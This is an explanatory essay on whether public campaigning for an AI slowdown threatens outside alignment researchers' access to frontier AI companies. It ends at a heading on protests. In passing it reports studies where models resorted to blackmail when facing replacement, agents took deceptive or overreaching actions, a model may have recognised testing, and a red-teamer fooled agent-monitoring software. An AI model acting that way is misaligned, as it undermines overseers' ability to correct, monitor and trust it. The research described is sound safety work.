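# Does public campaigning for an AI slowdown cost outside alignment researchers their access to frontier AI companies?

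## What do outside alignment researchers get from AI companies, and which research needs it?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to notice when they don't. Much of it concerns the most capable systems, which are trained by only a handful of companies, known as frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Some alignment researchers work for these companies. Many others work at universities, at nonprofits or on their own, and for part of their work they rely on the companies choosing to give them access to models, joint projects, mentoring and eventually jobs.

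Some of these outside researchers, and many people who share their worries, publicly call for AI development to slow down. People disagree about whether this is a good tactic. Some think that campaigning against the companies' main business will lead the companies to cut the outsiders off, while others think companies open up only under pressure. Judging between these views requires knowing what the outsiders stand to lose, because the threat of losing access matters little if their research doesn't need it.

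Slowdown advocacy means public campaigning to pause, slow or halt the development of the most capable AI systems. Open letters are its mildest form. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published a letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and thousands of people signed it. Other groups lobby legislators. ControlAI, for example, briefs members of parliament on the risk that AI could cause human extinction. PauseAI, which has volunteer groups in more than 15 countries and wants an international treaty, also holds street protests, and by its own count 300 people joined the one in London in 2026. Members of another group, Stop AI, have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Company executives may react differently to a blockade than to a signature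 on a letter, so evidence about one form of advocacy does not necessarily apply to the others.

### The levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) sorts access to a model by technical depth. Black-box access lets a researcher send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access adds the rest, including the activations inside the network, the gradients used in training, and the freedom to retrain the model. To judge what a company can take away, it is more useful to order access by how much it depends on the company's goodwill, from least to most.

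Open-weight models come lowest in that order. Their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek in China do so with leading models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have done so with weaker ones. A developer can stop publishing new models, but it cannot recall weights that people have already copied. With the weights on their own machines, researchers can study a network as it runs, which pure theory does not allow. Anthropic describes a tool for this that participants in its fellowship programme built and released. The tool partially maps the steps by which a model arrives at an output. Researchers elsewhere can use it to trace those steps in the models it supports, change a feature and see whether the output changes as they predicted.

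The public interface gives researchers a much shallower view than open weights do, but of much stronger models. It consists of the chat products and the API, which lets a customer's own software send prompts and receive answers. The company sells access to almost anyone and can close an account. Researchers can use it to test the closed models themselves, which they cannot do with open weights. Another group of Anthropic fellows put 16 leading models into simulated companies where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict of goals, models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists several problems with testing through the public interface: very low limits on the number of queries, updates in the middle of a test that make earlier results worthless, and providers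 that swap in a weaker model without notice when their servers are busy.

According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program*, people who work on safety topics the company considers high priority can apply for free API credits. OpenAI runs a similar scheme and is particularly interested in early-stage researchers who have little money. With credits, a student can repeat a test often enough to get a statistically meaningful result. Credits don't give researchers access to a different model, and Anthropic's scheme expressly excludes non-public ones.

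Early access does mean a different model, one the company has not yet released. A few independent evaluators, outside organisations that test models or examine a company's safety practices, may query the model at this stage, so they can find a dangerous capability while the company can still hold the model back. The company picks the evaluators and sets the dates. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to allow at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

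Companies also give some outside researchers unfiltered reasoning text. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often show customers only a summary. An evaluator who reads the original can tell whether a model is unable to do a task or is refusing or holding back. Some researchers also get unrestricted fine-tuning, which means further training on data they choose. This can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting tends to miss. Some companies sell a restricted form of fine-tuning to any customer. Companies give the unrestricted form, and the raw reasoning of closed models, to partners they select and can drop when the agreement ends.

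Companies also have models that no customer can use. Some are checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model saved at intervals during training. Researchers can use a series of checkpoints to find out when a tendency arose, which they can't learn from the finished model alone. Others are complete models that companies so far run only internally. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their newest models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

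The fullest outside look at such models came from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Its founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral outside body should develop tests for AI models, TIME reported in 2024. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning text. This access let METR study whether AI agents inside the companies might start running without anyone's knowledge or permission, a risk that exists before any customer has the model. Each company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information.

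Employee-level access, the highest level, gives outside researchers the same internal tools, documents and staff contacts as the company's own risk researchers, or nearly the same. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for some weeks and played the part of a misbehaving AI agent. With modest effort, the researcher managed to disable or fool the software Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. METR adds that monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. This kind of test requires more than access to the model, because it examines the company's own defences. The embedding agreements of 2026 cover this sort of access, which a company can end by asking the researcher to leave.

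Access laws still cover little. Where they don't apply, nearly all access from research credits upward is discretionary, which means a company chooses to grant it and can withdraw it. Mandated access is access that a law or regulator requires a company to give. An angry company can end discretionary access but can at most delay mandated access. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* still described third-party access as dependent on the developer's discretion and often limited to the black-box API.

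### Joint projects, mentors and jobs

Much of what the companies give is their staff's time. Company researchers write papers with outsiders, supervise newcomers and recommend them for jobs. A single employee can start a collaboration. According to METR, a member of Anthropic's staff started the one in which the METR researcher tested the monitoring software.

The hiring pipeline runs largely through fellowships. MATS, a nonprofit with bases in Berkeley and London, pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for about three months. Since late 2021 it has supported over 500 researchers and drawn on more than 100 mentors, some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and others from universities, governments and independent groups. In 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year. MATS advertises $6,400 a month for each member of the cohort starting in January 2027, plus up to $16,000 a month for computing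 on the technical tracks. Mentors rank the applicants they would like to work with, so a single company employee's opinion can affect a candidate's chances. MATS reports that 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in alignment, transparency and security. That figure combines jobs at AI companies with jobs elsewhere, so it doesn't show how much of the field's employment the companies control.

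Anthropic planned to pilot its own fellowship programme with 10 to 15 fellows. The company says that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and that over 35% of those in past cohorts joined it full-time to work on safety. If that share held for all 200, about 70 people would have joined, which is a lot in a field this small. OpenAI's similar pilot fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, The Next Web reported.

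Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's fellowship gives much privileged access to models. OpenAI states that its fellows get API credits but no access to internal systems. Anthropic's fellows work mainly with open models and public APIs, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*. The fellowships offer supervision, a stipend, about $15,000 a month for computing, and a chance at a job. A researcher who lost a fellowship place could therefore still use all the models that fellows use.

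### How much could continue without the companies' goodwill?

More than 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their fellowship, mostly using models that anyone can download or rent. A great deal of worthwhile alignment research evidently needs no inside access to models. It is less clear how much of this work the fellows would have done without their mentors, who propose the projects and know from their daily work which problems the company's models have. Philanthropists can replace the computing budget more easily than the mentors' knowledge.

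Researchers who lost the companies' favour would rely on open-weight models, so it matters how far these trail the frontier. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, and 158.2 for GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi. The gap between open and closed models had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

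Four months may well be too low. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would bring it closer to eight months. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6–7 months as of October 2026. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, finds a range of roughly three to seven months on Epoch's index since the release of DeepSeek's R1 model. It cautions that such indexes run every model in the same simple set-up, without the coding tools that developers train their models to use. All of these estimates treat released models as the frontier. Companies use their models internally for weeks or months before release, so even by Epoch's average, outsiders are probably more than five months behind the companies themselves.

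A lag of that size is an inconvenience for research on methods. Researchers can develop a technique for reading a model's internals, or for training it not to deceive, about as well on Kimi K2.6 as on GPT-5.5. But the lag prevents them from warning of a danger before the public encounters it, because the model they would need to study is always the newest one.

Some research also requires access to one particular system, because the question is about that system and even a stronger model cannot substitute for it. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that the public interface is not enough for this research either. A model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors' findings depend on their guesses about where to look. From outside, auditors cannot separate the model from the filters around it. A developer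 who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues compare this kind of audit to judging a piece of software without being able to read or change its source code. With gradients and activations, auditors can search for failures systematically and study the mechanisms behind them, and with fine-tuning they can look for dormant abilities. The paper also called for "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

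*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing on the grounds that it requires no assumptions about how a model works inside and that its results reflect how the system behaves in practice. But the paper claims that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, which is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that the minimum is not enough.

Outside auditors have since gained some access. As of early 2024, the publicly documented voluntary audits had relied almost entirely on black-box access. By 2026, METR was reading raw reasoning text from four companies' models and receiving non-public information about how the companies used and monitored them. Charnock and colleagues still class white-box access as "more innovative" rather than as current practice. Security concerns explain some of the companies' reluctance to grant it, but probably not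 all. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces that would let an auditor run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its parameters.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception in Apollo's tests, but Apollo raised the concern that the model might have recognised that it was being tested. Charnock and colleagues argue that full internal evaluation reports and transcripts could help to distinguish good behaviour from the effects of test-awareness. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, outside researchers can get those transcripts only from Anthropic.

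If every frontier company stopped its voluntary help for outside researchers, theory, governance research, interpretability and most work on training methods would continue, using models some months behind the best. Behavioural tests of released models would also continue, but someone else would have to pay for them, and the companies would have to leave the researchers' accounts open. Pre-release testing would end, as would outside study of frontier checkpoints, outside checks on the companies' internal agents and most independent verification of their safety claims. This assessment is based on the methods each kind of research uses, not a count of papers, so the proportions are uncertain. It does suggest that some researchers are much more exposed than others, since an independent evaluator could lose most of what makes its work possible, while a mathematician who works on alignment theory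 has almost nothing to lose except perhaps a future job.

### Losing access to a pause

Researchers might also lose access if slowdown advocacy succeeds. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that an AI pause would damage alignment research by confining researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. She argued that nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, so progress depends on repeated testing and correction. She thought a pause would interrupt this process because people could already align GPT-4 fairly well and would have little left to learn from it. She expected a pause to return the field to something like the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and, in her view, their theory and toy experiments achieved very little.

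Campaigners for a pause reply that safety work needs time above all, and that a pause would provide it. A critic in the discussion of Belrose's argument doubted that GPT-4 was good evidence of anything, because it might lack the internal structure that would make misaligned goals a concern. This objection weakens her claim that alignment was going well, but it strengthens her case against a pause, because if serious problems appear only in stronger systems, researchers need those systems to study them. Her history is also disputable. She gave much of the credit for well-behaved language models to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgements of a model's outputs to steer its training. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had developed that method by 2017 on Atari games and simulated robots, the sort of toy experiments she thought unproductive.

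The argument is also weaker now that downloadable models have improved. On Epoch AI's index, the original GPT-4 scores about 126, against 151.6 for Kimi K2.6. A pause that began now would leave outsiders with downloadable models well above the capability limit that worried Belrose. They would also have plenty of bad behaviour to investigate. METR found that agents at the four companies routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions when they faced hard tasks. Her general point still partly holds, because nobody can run experiments on models more capable than a pause allows.

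Belrose was also optimistic because neural networks are what she calls white boxes, which their makers can inspect and modify at will. That is true for anyone who has the weights. Outsiders can't study a closed model this way because the company that owns it has chosen to restrict access, and the company can grant partial access to some of them while refusing others.

A pause would affect outside researchers differently from a company's anger at their campaigning. Under a pause, the companies' own staff would have no stronger models to study either, and the campaign would have succeeded. If a company drops a researcher for signing a letter, new models keep arriving, and the company's employees and remaining partners go on studying them. The researcher bears that loss even if the campaign achieves nothing. Whether a pause would be good for alignment research is therefore a separate question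 from whether researchers lose out by asking for one. Only the second question is at issue here, and it covers the access and opportunities that a company withholds because it resents the campaigning.

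## Why might campaigning put that access at risk?

The blogger Scott Alexander set out the worry in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. In his Astral Codex Ten post *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, he asked why people who thought AI might end the world were on such good terms with the companies building it. Readers kept asking him why the movement didn't treat AI companies the way Greenpeace treats Exxon. He imagined oil firms and environmental activists belonging to a single "fossil fuel community" and going to the same parties, and said AI safety already worked like this. People worried about safety had helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

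Alexander answered that the movement had an alliance with the companies and would lose a lot by breaking it. He said many of the companies had safety teams that did good work, and that they funded these teams well and gave them the latest models "because the companies like AI safety". If the movement declared war, he wrote, "maybe we lose all these things". The hostility he had in mind ranged from glaring a little at a friend who takes a job building AI to agitating for rules that would hamstring the industry, but excluded anything violent or illegal.

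He thought war would also make it harder for the safety movement to recruit AI researchers. Most of those who didn't already work on safety were students, academics or open-source contributors who felt neutral or mildly positive about safety work and generally liked AI research. If the movement tried as hard as it could to stop that research, they might come to see it the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists, as a faction out to destroy their way of life. Even then, the movement could still convert a few of them.

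The last thing at stake was the companies' help with interim policies. Alexander knew of a team that was trying to get everyone to agree on how to publish potentially dangerous results, and the companies were listening to it. The companies might also help draft regulation. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had sometimes said he might slow down as the company got close to superintelligence, and other friendly companies might join him. Alexander was open to slowing AI, but not by making enemies of the companies. He was even willing to accept rules that let only three big companies do the research, very slowly, partly because those companies would be delighted with them.

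He also expected a shaming campaign to hurt mainly the companies that could be shamed, which he thought were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and to let firms that cared less about safety take the lead. His 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *Pause For Thought* warns that the companies most concerned about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so a badly enforced one would mainly hurt them. If those companies also give outside researchers the most access, campaigning puts the most strain on the relationships those researchers value most.

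### From company teams to outsiders

Alexander was writing about safety teams inside the companies. It isn't obvious whether his argument is stronger or weaker when applied to outside researchers.

Outside researchers are easier to drop than employees. A company that disbands its safety team loses people who make its products behave, and has to explain the decision to the rest of its staff. To drop an outside collaborator, it only has to let an agreement lapse or stop answering emails. But outsiders can offer a judgement that the company didn't pay for and doesn't control, which employees can't. That makes them useful to a company that wants officials or customers to believe its safety claims, even if it finds their associates irritating.

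The risk therefore depends largely on whether Alexander was right about why the companies were generous. If companies help researchers because they like them, hostility can end the help. If they help because they benefit, for example by learning of faults before release or getting a credible report to show a regulator, a company that cuts researchers off out of annoyance also hurts itself. Personal goodwill was a plausible explanation in 2022, when the field was small and many people in it were friends. It is less plausible for large companies with paying customers and regulators to satisfy, though the employees who arrange collaborations may still act out of sympathy.

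### The argument as five premises

With outsiders in place of company teams, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Outside researchers' access is discretionary, so companies can withdraw it.
2. Companies notice slowdown advocacy and resent it.
3. They hold researchers responsible for it as well as campaigners.
4. They respond by withdrawing access.
5. The resulting loss is greater than whatever the campaigning gains.

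The conclusion is that people who care about alignment research shouldn't campaign for a slowdown, or at least not in ways that antagonise the companies. Alexander didn't set out his reasoning in these steps and might word some of them differently, but an opponent could dispute any of them.

The premise that access is at the companies' discretion is the easiest to check, because it only requires reading contracts, programme terms and statutes. It holds for nearly all access at the level of research credits or above, except where a law applies.

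Companies will almost certainly notice people who block their doors or lobby legislators against them, but they may not resent it. An executive who privately wants the whole industry to slow down might welcome the pressure. Complaints in internal messages, or money spent on defeating the campaigners' bills, would be evidence of resentment, while public support for the campaigners' aims would be some evidence against it. A company's reaction also depends on the form of advocacy. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists many ways to slow AI, including persuading companies to adopt shared rules on when to pause deployment. A company seems very unlikely to end anyone's access for that.

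If a campaign angers a company, comparing a researcher who signed the campaign's letter with a similar researcher who didn't could show whom the company blames. If only the signatory loses access, the company blames individuals. If both lose it, the company blames the whole movement, and a researcher can't protect herself by keeping quiet. Campaigners would then be harming colleagues who never agreed to the campaign. If neither loses access, campaigning didn't put access at risk, at least for that company and that campaign. Companies would have little trouble telling campaigners from other researchers, since the movement argues about its divisions in public. In the online discussion *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, for example, one contributor writes that the people in "Camp A" are not immoral but must hear that their plan will kill everyone, and that campaigners sometimes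 have to shame people.

The fourth premise, withdrawal, is the hardest to test. Access ends for many ordinary reasons, such as an expired contract or a departing employee, and a company that retaliates has reason to cite one of them. Good evidence of retaliation would be a stated motive, a leaked message, or a pattern in which critics lose access sooner than comparable researchers who said nothing. A lack of known cases would be weaker evidence of tolerance than it seems, because if researchers believe the threat and keep quiet, companies have nobody to punish. Researchers who campaign openly and keep their access are better evidence, because a company could have retaliated against them and didn't.

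The last premise weighs a loss to research against a gain in time, so no record of company behaviour could settle it. Someone who thinks alignment researchers are close to a solution will value their access highly, while someone who thinks they have no chance of finishing before dangerous systems arrive will value it little, and can accept the other four premises and still campaign.

The premises also all have to be true. Suppose the first is certain for early access to unreleased models, and each of the next three has a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it. The chance that campaigning leads to a loss of access is then only about a third. The 70% is illustrative, but it shows that an argument can be convincing at every step and still be more likely wrong than right. Even so, a one-in-three chance of losing most outside testing of unreleased models would be serious.

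### Four routes to a loss

An executive angered by the campaigning might cut off the researchers involved. Companies could also withdraw access for at least three other reasons that don't require anyone to be angry.

Deliberate retaliation means that a company drops a researcher to punish her or to warn others. Because the aim is to hurt her, the company would probably also withdraw perks that carry no security risk, such as free API credits. The retaliation should end if she stops campaigning. Campaigning by some people could also improve other researchers' access, through what political strategists call the radical flank effect, in which people with extreme demands make moderates look reasonable. Anton Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, a 2026 essay against pause advocacy, argues that the effect requires a moderate wing with the same broad goals and softer methods, and that the pause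 movement has no such wing in the US Congress. Moderate Democrats rejected a proposed moratorium on new data centres outright. Among researchers, though, a moderate wing clearly exists, since an evaluator who wants to inspect models is asking for much less than a campaigner who wants them stopped. A company under attack from campaigners might therefore be more willing to work with the evaluator. Leicht also expects politicians to condemn the pause because doing so is an easy way to show that they aren't against technology. Researchers could come under similar pressure to disown the campaigners, which would harm them even if they kept all their access.

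A company may also fear leaks, or hostile use of what a researcher finds. Someone who reads a model's raw reasoning text will sometimes see things that could embarrass the company. If she also lobbies for a ban on training such models, the company's lawyers may worry that she will use a damaging transcript in her campaign, and may advise against admitting her even if everyone likes her. A company acting from caution rather than spite would restrict deep access first and leave API credits alone, and it might settle for tighter confidentiality terms instead of refusing access. Researchers can ease this fear, unlike a grudge, by agreeing in advance how they will handle what they learn.

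The third way campaigning could reduce access is through its effect on the companies' own staff. A collaboration that one sympathetic employee started can end when that employee leaves. Alexander thought a shaming campaign might slow the safety-minded companies partly because their employees would grumble and quit. Some campaigners would welcome that. Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, calls working at an AI company "evil" in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* (2025). If she persuades the most conscientious employees to resign, outside researchers will lose the people most willing to help them. Managers may also trust the remaining employees less if those employees' friends are protesting outside. All this could happen without the company deciding anything about outsiders, and the researchers affected might never learn why they lost access.

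Finally, fewer machine-learning researchers might enter alignment research. This is Alexander's point about recruits, and it doesn't involve companies withdrawing access. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher whom Grace quotes, feared that a push for regulation would fail and leave AI researchers regarding safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". The damage would be slow and hard to measure, and a law guaranteeing evaluators access would not repair it.

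### Ngo's two futures

Richard Ngo developed this fear about recruitment and culture in September 2023 in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a series of short posts. He worked at OpenAI at the time and declared this as a conflict of interest. In the first of his two scenarios, the safety community becomes the group that knows most about cutting-edge models. Talented young researchers come because it is the best place to talk about how the models work, much as early programmers gathered around computers. They absorb the main ideas about alignment, experiment constantly and develop good intuitions. When the public eventually demands regulation, plenty of competent and reasonable people are available to staff the institutions.

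In the second scenario, the community comes to resemble the environmental movement, reaching more people but alienating many of the most competent ones. Ngo said that someone had already called a friend of his, a machine-learning researcher, "worse than Hitler", and that some people hesitated to pay for ChatGPT because it felt like contributing to the problem. Advocates obstruct useful alignment work, including research on models' internals, because they fear the work will speed up AI or help someone misuse it. The resulting regulations have many loopholes because the movement cares more about making a statement than about details. Researchers struggle to get access to models in this future too, but because of the advocates' suspicions rather than retaliation by companies.

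Ngo admitted that he had exaggerated both pictures. One commenter replied that the same exaggeration could just as easily favor the activists. In that version, the technical community might make steady progress that comes too late, and meanwhile draw more talent into building AI. The activists might assemble a broad coalition, win national legislation and, like the climate movement, move hundreds of billions of dollars into solutions. Ngo accepted that he was appealing to intuition. He said that he too would like AI to develop more slowly, and that the disagreement was more about culture than policy. He also doubted that the climate comparison applied, because alignment research has less clear measures of success than renewable energy and is less short of money. He asked advocates to think about their effect on the community's culture, not to stop.

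The scenarios are little stronger as evidence than a few anecdotes. They are useful mainly because they describe a harm that a count of cancelled contracts would miss. That harm may also be greater now. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that companies and well-funded nonprofits increasingly do the safety research that universities might once have done. If so, newcomers are learning the field in places where the companies have more influence, and a reputation for hostility could damage a career more than it would have in a university department.

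### Punishment or betrayal?

Alexander framed the choice as whether to "cooperate" or "defect". In game theory, defecting means exploiting a partner who has cooperated. Grace replied in December 2022 that the framing was wrong. She argued that asking for caution serves AI researchers' interests too, because they presumably don't want to destroy the world and many of them think AI might do so. In a survey she cites, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction at 5–10%. She also argued that researchers have no moral right to endanger everyone else, so trying to restrain them doesn't wrong them. And she saw little cooperation in safety people keeping quiet about what they want while the other side builds dangerous machines.

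Grace did not deny that the companies might react badly. She wanted people to say "we might get punished" instead of "we shouldn't defect", because "defect" makes a risky act sound wrong. She added that calling campaigning a betrayal could lead the companies to see it as one, just as a man who kept describing harmless evenings with friends as cheating on his partner would eventually upset his partner.

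Her moral point seems right, but it doesn't answer most of the practical argument, because losing access hurts a researcher just as much when she has done nothing wrong. The survey is also weaker support than it looks. Someone who believes that a technology carries a 5% risk of catastrophe can still resent an outsider who wants to shut down his project, and the executives who decide on access may not think like the median researcher.

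Grace's second reply is a stronger objection to Alexander's conclusion. She asked who "we" were supposed to be. If slowdown advocacy would harm the safety community's friendship with the companies, plenty of people outside that community also want to survive, and they could campaign instead. Even if Alexander's fears were all correct, it would follow only that people with access to lose should leave the campaigning to others. This works only if companies can and do distinguish between the two groups, rather than treating anyone who talks about extinction as part of the same movement.

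### Does the fear already keep people quiet?

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, supplies many of the people and much of the money in AI safety. In a comment of 23 or 24 December 2025, Elmore wrote that its members assume AI safety means staying "on the good side of the AI labs". She thought most of their reasons for dismissing a pause came down to fear for their reputation with the industry and their access to it. She also thought technical researchers found it especially hard to consider other approaches, because they had trained for technical work and it carried the most status.

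Her comment is about other people's motives, and she had a stake in the matter. She knew the movement well after a decade as an organiser in it, but she had also fallen out with it. She made the comment under a post in which she was raising money for PauseAI US, and on 25 December she announced in *"Influence from within" on AI doesn't work, so bye bye* that she was leaving the forum. Even if she read her former colleagues correctly, her comment shows only that they expect companies to punish campaigners. Finding out whether companies actually do so requires looking at what has happened to critics.

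Other people in the same thread doubted her account. One thought the disagreement was mostly about ordinary uncertainties, such as how the public would receive a pause movement and how much safety work people can do inside the companies. Another pointed out that PauseAI US had done very well in the forum's donation vote the year before, and that some of Elmore's angriest comments about closeness to the industry had received many upvotes. In an earlier exchange in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a forum user guessed that most members opposed a pause because they thought it would increase overall risk. The essay *We're Not Ready* raises one such risk, that campaigners would get only a partial pause.

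People may prefer to give these reasons because they are at least as respectable as a fear of losing access. Someone who depends on a company's goodwill may sincerely find the arguments against a pause more convincing than she otherwise would, and neither she nor Elmore could easily tell. If the fear does influence people this way, campaigners have already lost some potential supporters without any company having to withdraw access.

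## Have AI companies punished critics, or staff who work with outsiders?

AI companies have put pressure on some of their critics, and around the start of October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers after investigating their contacts with an outsider. But there is no known case of a company cutting off an outside researcher because she campaigned for a slowdown. The cases are still relevant, because a company that sends legal demands to people who criticise its corporate structure might also drop researchers who want to halt its main business. Most of the cases involve OpenAI, so they are better evidence about that company than about the industry.

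### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

In 2025 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, which was trying to restructure as a more ordinary for-profit business. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, was suing it over the plan. During the lawsuit, OpenAI used subpoenas to demand documents from several small nonprofits that had also criticised the plan.

A sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode. Encode had helped to draft SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblower protection at large AI companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. OpenAI also subpoenaed Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, a watchdog that had published a 50-page report on the company. Field (2025) reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate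 OpenAI* that Johnston's roommate messaged him on the evening of 19 August to say that a man was at the door with legal documents.

Calvin said little until the governor had signed SB 53, and then published his story. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded by publishing the list of documents OpenAI had demanded. *OpenAI #15*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, transcribes all nine requests. Several concern Musk, but others are much broader. OpenAI asked for the identity of everyone who had funded Encode, with amounts and dates, and for everything Encode had on OpenAI's governance. The seventh request covers all documents and communications about SB 53, which would include Calvin's private messages to legislators and former OpenAI employees.

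Kwon said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He called subpoenas a routine step in litigation. He said that lawyers normally begin by asking for "all" documents and then negotiate, and that the subpoena to Johnston did not mention SB 53. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed the bill. The Decoder reported that Ann O'Leary, an attorney for OpenAI, likewise said the company wanted to expose conflicts of interest.

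Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, disputed this. He pointed out that Encode was not a party to the lawsuit. It had filed a friend-of-the-court brief on one legal question, as Delaware's attorney general had, and the brief already said who funded it. Page knew of three other nonprofits that had received subpoenas, and none of them had filed a brief. All four had campaigned against the restructuring and publicly criticised Musk.

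Page had worked with several of these groups on one of those campaigns, so he was not neutral. But his comparison is hard to reconcile with Kwon's explanation that OpenAI was only following up on people who had entered the case. OpenAI could answer that a secret backer would be unlikely to reveal himself, and Kwon did say that some of the groups had appeared suddenly. Futurism reported Johnston's reply that the Midas Project was 19 months old and had once written that Musk's company made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison".

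The journalist Timothy Lee suggested a less sinister explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and not supervised them closely. Mowshowitz objected that Kwon could have said so and apologised, but defended the demands instead. Kwon's defence suggests that OpenAI's leaders were willing to stand by the subpoenas, but it doesn't show that they had planned them as intimidation.

OpenAI gained little from the subpoenas. Encode refused to hand over its private communications, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied to its objection. According to Law360's *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, a magistrate judge blocked further demands for evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Faces IPO Challenges Even After Court Victory Over Musk* (2026) reports that a judge had dismissed Musk's suit by May 2026. The episode still burdened the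 nonprofits. Encode has three full-time employees, and Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Johnston said that insurance brokers refused to cover his organisation after the press reported its involvement in the lawsuit.

The groups had campaigned over who controls OpenAI and what it must disclose, not over slowing AI down. The subpoena to Encode does cover coordination with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, but it lists the institute next to Musk, one of its early donors, and its questions concern OpenAI and the lawsuit rather than a pause. The published accounts don't mention anyone losing access to a model. In the reply defending the subpoenas, Kwon also took credit for OpenAI's work with the American and British government institutes that test its models. At least in that reply, he treated outside testers as good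 for the company's reputation and outside campaigners as possible agents of a rival.

### When researchers lose their accounts

A ban from a company's product is closer to what outside researchers fear, because it takes away something they work with. The best-known example comes from social media. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and other researchers behind the Ad Observatory at New York University. The project studied how advertisers chose their targets, using a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements Facebook showed to volunteers. Edelson said more than two dozen other researchers and journalists also lost data they had been getting through the project.

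Facebook said that the extension collected information about people without their consent, and cited its obligations under a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, and that Facebook wanted to stop work that exposed its problems. Within days, a senior official at the commission wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, that the order did not prevent the company from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The letter removed much of Facebook's justification but did not lead the company to restore the researchers' accounts.

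Some AI companies have also suspended the accounts of people doing research in the public interest, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024). The clearest public example is Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Reid Southen, an artist who works on films, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, showed that the generator would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. They say Midjourney banned Southen after he reported his first results, and again when he opened a new account. The company also added a line to its terms warning that people who used the service to try to infringe copyright could face a permanent ban or legal action.

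Slowdown advocacy played no part in either dispute. Both companies had reason to dislike what the researchers were finding, and both could cite a rule that the researchers' methods had arguably broken. Safety researchers often give companies such grounds to act against them. For example, someone who tests whether a chatbot will help build a weapon sends much the same prompts as someone who wants the weapon. If the company bans her, outsiders can't tell whether it is punishing a critic or an automated filter closed her account without anyone knowing who she was.

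### Protests and the San Francisco lockdown

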